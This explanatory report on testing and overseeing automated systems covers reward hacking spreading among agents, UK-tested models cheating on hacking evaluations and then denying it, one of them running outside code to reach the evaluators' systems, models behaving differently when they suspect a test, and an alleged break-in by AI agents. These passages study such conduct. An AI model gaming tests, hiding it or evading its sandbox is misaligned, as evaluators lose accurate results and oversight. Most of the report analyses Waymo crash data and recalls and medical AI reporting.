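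*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. Of the agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated after seeing it. Testing an agent alone may therefore greatly understate how often it would cheat in a team.

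Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether models cheated in its tests of hacking skill. All five models it examined did, and most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In one test that was impossible because of a setup error, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds because the program it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

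### When a model suspects a test

Unlike a car in a crash test, a language model can infer from clues in its instructions, such as an invented company name or a convenient shortcut, that it may be in a test. If it then behaves differently, the test does not measure how it behaves in ordinary use.

In 2015, American regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an emissions test and make the cars run more cleanly until it was over. Volkswagen's engineers had programmed this deliberately, but a language model can learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

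Advanced models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in one run in 1,000 when it suspects a test and in one run in 20 when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95% of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour in about 0.3% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real use, it will misbehave there about 4.5% of the time, or 13 times as often. More test runs would make the 0.3% estimate more precise but would not correct for this difference.

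The rates in this example are invented, and a model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't prove that its behaviour changes. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found experimental evidence that such suspicion can affect behaviour. The OpenAI models they studied took fewer covert actions, such as hiding what they had done, when their reasoning included the idea that they were in a test. Suspicion could also have the opposite effect, since a model might cheat more if its reasoning included the idea that nothing was real and cheating would do no harm.

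Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real use, or compare runs in which the model's output mentioned a possible test with runs in which it did not. Neither method is complete, since a model may detect signs of a test without mentioning them. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* therefore considers audits before release together with monitoring during use and investigation of incidents.

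### Government tests before release

Governments that test general-purpose models before release mostly measure dangerous abilities. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements with major developers to check unreleased models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also examines autonomous behaviour, influence over people and the strength of a model's safeguards, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

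These tests need a different calculation from the one for consistency, because an attacker who can recognise a working cyberattack needs only one success. If a model produces a working attack in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A model may therefore be too unreliable to handle refunds but still dangerous if a criminal can keep trying. A model that passes a government's security tests may also make frequent mistakes at work.

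President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a new voluntary framework. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop the benchmarks used to decide which models it covers, Roll Call (2026) reported. The NSA's director decides whether each model is covered, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, according to an analysis on the legal commentary site Mondaq.

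The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the benchmarks are classified and that the NSA administers them. One reason for the secrecy is that a published test of hacking skill could help attackers and let developers train for it. But outsiders cannot tell how many times the testers repeat a task, what score causes concern, or whether they check for test awareness.

People also disagree about whether the framework is really voluntary. The order says it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The White House also denied that it was overseeing AI models and called such oversight government overreach, according to the law firm King & Spalding. But PPC Land, a trade news site, compares the framework to a mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025.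 The Mondaq analysis predicts that developers may find it hard to refuse because doing so could damage their reputation and attract national security scrutiny.

If that prediction is right, developers may face much of the pressure of licensing without knowing what they have to show. A licence normally comes with published criteria and a way to appeal, but the framework's benchmarks are classified.

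## Crash rates of driverless cars in service

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. That is enough for researchers to count crashes instead of predicting them. The count also includes crashes in situations that no test designer anticipated. To interpret it, researchers need to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles.

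### How to compare a robotaxi with a human driver

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers, based on the crash reports it files with NHTSA. Through June 2026, its driverless cars were in about 182 crashes that injured somebody, or 0.67 per million miles. Waymo estimates the rate for human drivers in the same areas at 3.77 per million miles, which makes its own rate 82% lower.

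The crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare fairly, partly because crash rates vary greatly by location. Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. The injury crash rate of its San Francisco robotaxis is 90% below the San Francisco benchmark, but only 66% below the Phoenix one. Waymo therefore uses local crash records and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also excludes freeways from both rates.

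NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer on those measures than they are.

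A less obvious mistake is to compare the rate of crashed robotaxis with the rate of crashes among human drivers. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the 3.3 figure. A fleet as safe as human drivers would seem to crash almost twice as often as they do if its rate were compared with 1.9.

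### Waymo's results through June 2026

Waymo's figures cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and include crashes that were other drivers' fault. The confidence intervals below reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crash counts and treat the human crash rate as exact.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
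|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, so any serious doubt has to be about the benchmark. In that benchmark, San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, but only 30% of Waymo's miles were driven there. Without San Francisco, the reduction in injury crashes is 73%.

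The improvement also varies by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had about 404. They had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. But they had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than expected, and these made up almost half of all their injury crashes.

Waymo's staff developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, covered 7.1 million miles up to October 2023. According to Jang's summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), they found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported ones. The team's next paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into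 11 types. The reduction in injury crashes has stayed at around 80% while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

### An insurer-funded study

The best check on Waymo's analysis is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded group that runs crash tests. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared robotaxis with human drivers using crashes from 2021 to 2024. They read the companies' description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. For example, a driver would probably report a crash that set off an airbag, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left.

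Only 22% of 736 crashes passed this test, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Those that passed included 64 crashes by driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 60% to 76%, allowing only for chance in Waymo's count.

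The same crash files can give accurate figures that favour either critics or supporters of driverless cars, depending on which crashes are counted. Jang found 455 reported crashes of driverless Waymos in the same years. Counting all of them gives about nine per million miles, more than twice the human rate. That comparison would be unfair, because the 455 include scrapes that few people would report.

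The IIHS result also varies between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than the 90% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo finds. Waymo (2025) notes that Californian police records miss many crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. But Los Angeles is in California too, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Robotaxis in San Francisco may be better at avoiding injuries than at avoiding property damage.

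IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes across all four cities, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The two analyses share some data, but IIHS decided for itself what to count, so the agreement is good evidence that Waymo did not get its result by choosing a method that favoured its cars.

Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which it carried out with the reinsurance company Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to human drivers of recent car models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Because Waymo took part in the study, the results are not independent of the company.

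### Tesla and the other operators

There are no comparable figures for other companies because, according to IIHS, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 for Zoox, which Amazon owns. These counts can't be converted into crash rates without mileage, and ten crashes over one million miles would be a far worse record than ten over 20 million.

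The study does not cover Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla has published crash figures for its driver-assistance system, but a human supervises that system and can correct its mistakes, so the figures do not show how safely the software drives alone.

Jang compares the kinds of crash automated vehicles have, which doesn't require mileage data. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, a driverless vehicle was the one behind about 12 times for every 100 times it was the one in front (95% interval, 5 to 23). For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Without Waymo, the estimate is 14 per 100, but the interval is wider, from 0 to 45. The method cannot show whether a company's vehicles crash often, because a fleet with an unusual mix of crashes could still have far too many.

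### Whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At those rates, the number of deaths to expect over Waymo's mileage is between

271.3 million × 1.1 / 100 million ≈ 3.0

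and

271.3 million × 1.4 / 100 million ≈ 3.8

This is only a rough guide, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, which Waymo's analysis does not cover. The national rate also counts a death in a two-car crash once for both cars, whereas a robotaxi tally would include every death in a crash involving a robotaxi. A properly matched figure could therefore be higher or lower.

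Waymo's analysis counted three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. Robotaxis have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In August 2026, after the period Waymo analysed, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A comparison that ignores fault would count both crashes against Waymo, as it would against any human driver in the same position.

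Suppose the true total through June 2026 was one death, and that human drivers would have had 3.4, the middle of the range. If robotaxis were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of seeing one death or none would be

e^(−3.4) × (1 + 3.4) ≈ 15%

One death is compatible with robotaxis being either as safe as human drivers or five times safer. Human drivers could plausibly have had so few deaths, and robotaxis that were five times safer would still have about an even chance of at least one. Three deaths would be close to the number expected with human drivers. Even no deaths would only just have been convincing evidence that robotaxis are safer, since human drivers would have about a 3% chance of the same record.

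It may become clear whether driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers before they have driven the billions of miles needed to confirm a 20% improvement, because larger differences are easier to detect. Over a billion miles, human drivers would have about 12 deaths and a fleet with one-fifth the death rate would have two or three, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

Until then, the argument that robotaxis prevent deaths has to rest on less direct evidence. The strongest evidence is the low number of serious injuries, because many fatal crashes resemble crashes that injure people badly. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, Waymo ran these simulations itself, and simulating crashes that human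 drivers had would not reveal the kinds of fatal mistake that only software makes.

### NHTSA's crash-reporting order

Most of the robotaxi data comes from a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021. The order currently applies to 106 named companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving, or with driver assistance that steers and controls speed under human supervision. These companies must report crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

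NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out the current rules. A company has five days to report a crash if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. For automated driving, the five-day rule also applies if a vehicle had to be towed.

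Companies report the less serious crashes of automated vehicles once a month. Since June 2025, they have had to report such a crash only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle was the only one involved, or it struck another vehicle or object. Before that, they had to report a crash that caused any damage. NHTSA also dropped its one-day deadline for some reports, and it no longer requires duplicate reports from several companies or monthly reports from companies that had no crashes. It estimates that companies will now spend about 19,200 hours a year on reporting instead of 31,300.

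As a result, if another driver lightly bumps a stopped robotaxi, the company usually no longer has to report it. NHTSA says such reports rarely help it find defects. But if a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the car behind taps its bumper, that crash may now go unreported, even though the robotaxi helped cause it. After the change, the data also still include minor crashes in which the robotaxi hit something but leave out many in which something hit the robotaxi. No crash records for human drivers follow that rule, so Waymo stopped publishing a comparison for crashes of every severity. The comparisons for crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags are unaffected.

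Most of the 14 comments that NHTSA received this spring supported keeping the order, but many asked for changes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' group, wanted five business days instead of five calendar days. Others wanted independent checks of the reports. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that IIHS wants a national system that collects data on mileage as well as crashes, because reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

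NHTSA left the order unchanged. It describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for defects rather than a way to compare companies, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for finding defects, but it leaves the United States without an official crash rate for any robotaxi company. The public can see Waymo's crash rate only because Waymo chooses to publish its mileage. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and could add a mileage requirement then.

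### Can a company grade its own driving?

Waymo has an interest in the result of its comparison. It answers that anyone can download its crash lists and mileage and repeat the calculation, and that NHTSA can act against companies that fail to report. The IIHS study strengthens this reply, but it also relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions the companies wrote.

Jang found evidence that those descriptions can mislead. He had an AI model classify crashes from the text alone and checked its answers against other fields in the reports. In 26 crashes, those fields showed the automated vehicle hitting the other one, but the model identified only seven of them. The text also often left out relevant facts. Of 512 crashes for which the report named a police agency, the model classed 240 as unlikely to be reported to the police, nearly always because the description did not mention the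 police. This could have affected the IIHS count of police-reportable crashes. It matters less for counts of injuries and airbag deployments, which companies report in separate fields.

Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so they carry fewer people who could be hurt. Jang found that the robotaxi was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. Somebody was injured in 28% of fairly serious crashes involving a driverless vehicle, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When the robotaxi was occupied, the injury rate was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%, so empty seats cannot explain most of the improvement.

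### Choosing the human driver

Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with the average for all drivers, including drunk and tired ones. This is a lower standard than the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. Waymo argues that the average shows how robotaxis change current road safety, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

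That is a fair account of the data, but it does not answer the objection. The size of the difference is a better response. If careful drivers had half the average injury-crash rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. To match Waymo, they would need a rate less than a fifth of the average.

The benchmark also isn't matched to the hours when robotaxis drive. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison is unfair to robotaxis if they do a larger share of their driving then than other cars do. The results cannot be extended to places unlike the five cities, none of which has much snow. The IIHS study left out interstates and other freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

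### What an average can hide

Waymo's figures combine every version of its software since 2020. The company says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that it assesses each release separately before using it. More than 200 million of the 271 million miles were driven after 2024, so the average mostly reflects recent software. But a bad update would barely change the average. A version that doubled the injury-crash rate for 5 million miles would add only three or four crashes to the total of 182.

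An average crash rate can also hide a particular dangerous behaviour. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled the cars in June 2026 after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. A robotaxi that enters a construction site, passes a stopped school bus or blocks an ambulance without hitting anything adds miles but no crash, so it slightly lowers the crash rate. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

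Waymo points out that its figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi that has stopped in the road. They do not include harm to a patient waiting for an ambulance that a stopped robotaxi has blocked. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, argues that people should judge the technology by millions of miles of data and not by "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported. He is right about judging whether robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do. But a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a defect that its maker has to fix, and regulators have to examine individual events to find it.

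## Incident reports, investigations and recalls

Regulators learn of individual incidents mainly from reports. A report can lead to an investigation, and an investigation to a recall, a manufacturer's formal remedy for a safety defect. For an AI system, the remedy is often a software update. A company can update a whole fleet in days, but finding out whether the update worked can take months.

### From a report to a recall

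NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for possible vehicle defects by reviewing drivers' complaints, news stories, manufacturers' data and the crash reports that robotaxi companies must file. If a possible defect looks serious, the office opens a *preliminary evaluation* and sends the company questions. It may go on to an *engineering analysis*, which examines the cause more closely and can include vehicle tests. NHTSA can then ask for a recall, and order one if the company refuses. It rarely has to order one, because companies usually recall their vehicles first.

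NHTSA hears about crashes quickly, but not always about near misses. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo vehicle struck a child who had run into the road near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency's defects office the same day and filed the required crash report five days later. The agency opened an investigation.

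Some investigations end without a finding against the company. Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a 14-month investigation of 22 incidents, 17 of them collisions. NHTSA found no systemic safety violations, though Waymo had issued recalls while the investigation was open.

### When the remedy is an update

In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to owners, but many never take their cars to a dealer for the repair. Waymo owns all its robotaxis and updates them itself, so it can repair every car.

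The repair may come before the recall. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May, covers 1,212 vehicles with software older than a November 2024 release. The recall mainly recorded a change the company had already made. That record is still useful because it publicly commits the company to a description of the defect and the remedy, which NHTSA can later check. If the company had only sent out the update, outsiders might never have learned of the defect.

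Companies often call these recalls "voluntary", which means only that NHTSA did not order them.

A company may also have to file a recall before it has a fix. When Waymo recalled its cars over flooded roads in 2026, it restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps as an interim remedy. NHTSA (2026) told the company to amend its report once it could describe the final remedy. The interim remedy narrowed the cars' operating domain, which is easier to check than a change in how they drive.

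### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one media report as evidence and no reports from the manufacturer. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

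Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software update dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in all its cars between 5 and 17 November. Meanwhile, the Austin school district in Texas had documented 19 violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that a student was still crossing the street during one of them. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, quotes the district's complaint that five of the violations came after a reassuring letter from Waymo on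 5 November. Those five do not prove that the fix failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children get on and off buses, The Robot Report wrote. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would do so, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

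NHTSA followed up on 3 December with a long list of questions in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked for video of each incident and details of the role of remote staff, the reasons for the car's decisions and the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus. A company that does not answer fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

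Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 5 December and filed the report on 10 December. Its safety board had decided on the recall the day before the announcement, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, that Waymo believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance".

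### More violations after the fix

On the morning of 12 January 2026, another driverless Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

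On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall has worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, but it could lead to a new or wider recall.

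Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's blog post on the NHTSA filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The post notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

The fix did not end the violations, but it may have reduced them. Eight weeks passed between the Atlanta incident and 17 November 2025, while the following year contained about 35 school weeks. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 35 in the second, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen 60%, from 2.5 to 1. The fleet was also changing, and schools may have watched it more closely after the publicity. The actual counts are confidential, so nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can make this comparison.

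Waymo's reply can be tested in a similar way. The 12 citations in its recall report came within 51 days, or about 1.65 a week. There were roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026, so at that rate the fleet would have received about 33 citations. Receiving none suggests, by the formula for failure-free trials, that the rate fell by about 90% or more, provided that Waymo's statement is complete and the authorities were still issuing citations as readily as before. But the statement's wording also suggests that citations continued for months after the fix Waymo had declared complete. If so, later changes may account for much of the improvement.

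The share of stopped buses that the cars passed is harder to estimate. Waymo's safety chief said in January that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", Education Week (2026) reported. If that means 3,000 a week, and the same was true in the autumn, 12 citations would be one per 1,800 encounters. If only a tenth of those buses had stopped with their lights flashing, the rate would be one per 180 stopped buses. Both figures leave out uncited violations. NHTSA's question about encounters with stopped buses was therefore one of the most important in its letter.

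### Closed freeways

Waymo's other repeated problem involved freeway construction. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall on 8 June.

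In the 17 June version of its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said only that the remedy would improve performance around construction zones. It described the remedy more fully in an amended version on 2 July. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began returning cars to the freeways on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June.

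The incidents started again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, uses Waymo's filings to count eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three cars entered an active closure near Burlingame on 5 November and that another tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic the next day.

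California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues Waymo's state permit, barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". A spokesperson said the entries had happened despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also paused freeway driving in its other markets, ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reported.

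Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The first concerned closed freeway lanes. It had no remedy yet, so Waymo kept its cars off freeways as an interim measure. The second concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had already finished the update for the second recall on 6 November.

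The vehicle numbers in these cases look inconsistent, but they count different groups of cars:

| Date | Action | Vehicles | Which cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | First school-bus investigation | 2,000 | NHTSA's early estimate of the fifth-generation fleet |
| December 2025 | School-bus recall | 3,067 | Cars that had run the affected software |
| June 2026 | Freeway recall | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars able to drive on freeways without a driver |
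| November 2026 | School-bus recall query | 2,895 | Fifth-generation cars |
| November 2026 | Two further recalls | 4,488 each | The whole driverless fleet, fifth and sixth generations |

The query covers 172 fewer cars than the recall under review, probably because Waymo had since retired some of them. The June number is larger because the fleet was growing.

### Checking that a fix works

In both cases, the same dangerous behaviour seems to have had more than one cause. Waymo changed the software that made its cars move out of a school bus's way, but in January a person gave a car the wrong answer. In Phoenix the cars missed signs for closed ramps. In the Bay Area they drove between cones, partly because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. An engineer can replay the original situation in a simulator to show that a particular error is gone, but not that the car will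 stay behind every stopped bus.

A regulator should judge a remedy by whether it stops the dangerous behaviour, whatever the cause. NHTSA did this in its December letter by asking about any car that passed a bus with its stop arm out, whatever the reason. Mistakes by a remote assistant should count too, even though a company could reasonably object that this holds its software responsible for them. The assistant is part of the service, and a child crossing the road is in the same danger whether the assistant or the software is at fault.

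Checking whether a fix worked also takes time. At 1.65 citations a week, there is about a 4% chance of two school weeks without a citation even if the fix did nothing. Two such weeks are fairly good evidence that the fix did something, but showing that it removed at least 90% of the problem takes about 18 weeks without a citation, or half a school year.

Even that calculation is too optimistic for the freeway incidents, because they were not independent. The 13 incidents in April and May happened on three days, when several cars with the same software met the same roadworks. If a fleet goes a month without an incident, the software may have improved, or the cars may not have met a difficult closure.

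California and NHTSA also place the burden of proof differently. Before its cars can return to the state's freeways, Waymo has to give California sufficient evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. After the school-bus recall, the cars stayed on the road, and NHTSA has to show that the remedy was inadequate. California's approach gives more protection if a fix fails. But if the fix works, keeping robotaxis off the freeway may lead some passengers to travel with a human driver, who may be more likely to crash. A sensible compromise would be to restrict a car only in the situation where it failed, as Austin did when it asked Waymo to restrict its cars at school pick-up times.

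### Reports about medical AI

In the United States, too, manufacturers usually decide whether to recall a medical device. A recall may be a correction, such as a software update, that leaves the device in the hospital. The FDA keeps the incident reports it receives in a public database called MAUDE.

Boris Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched MAUDE for reports about AI devices that reached the market between 2010 and 2023. They linked 943 reports to a group of 823 devices. More than 90% of the reports concerned two products, a blood glucose meter and a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes. Hundreds of devices had no reports.

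It is unlikely that so many devices never failed. If scan-reading software and a radiologist both miss a tumour, no one knows there is an error to report. When another doctor finds the tumour a year later, they may not know that the first hospital used AI. Babic and colleagues argue that the reporting system was built for devices that break, and captures little about problems such as drift. Records of road incidents are also patchy, since districts with cameras on their buses will record more violations than districts without them.

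*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum by Tinglong Dai and colleagues, covered 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them were recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were involved in 109 of these, and about 43% of all the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, meaning tests of the device with patients or their data.

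The study cannot prove that better testing before release would have caught many of these errors, though this is plausible. In 2024, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published validation for 226 of 521 authorised AI devices. Part of the association may also come from differences between companies. Publicly traded firms made about half of the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because they sell more units and have more customers to notice faults.

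The share of early recalls also needs careful interpretation, because many of the devices were only a few years old, leaving little time for late recalls. A device authorised in 2023 could not yet have been recalled in its fifth year.

### The surgical navigation reports

Reuters (2026), in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts*, examined individual devices. Its main example was TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The maker added AI in 2021. In about three years before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By late 2025 it had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. At least ten people had been injured. Two of them had strokes after damage to an artery, and both sued.

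Reuters also counted 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The rest could involve anything, including hardware faults such as a broken cable and algorithm errors that nobody suspected.

The increase for TruDi is alarming, but the reports do not show that AI caused it. Reports rose from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (100 in four years), roughly a ninefold increase. If surgeons later performed nine times as many operations a year with the system, the rate per operation would not have changed. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report events they would once have ignored. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, replied that the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence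 of a causal link.

Integra is right about what a report can establish, and the FDA warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified. But the same gaps prevent anyone from concluding that the AI was safe. To settle the question, investigators would need the number of operations before and after the change. They would also need recordings from the injured patients' surgeries, to compare the instrument's position on the screen with its real position. Even a confirmed injury doesn't show that the navigation was wrong, because a surgeon can damage an artery without any navigation error.

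These reports are most useful for deciding what to investigate. A ninefold rise is a good reason for a regulator to demand usage figures and logs, just as one video from Atlanta was a good reason to question Waymo.

### Should OpenAI have foreseen the break-in?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July break-in by the company's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

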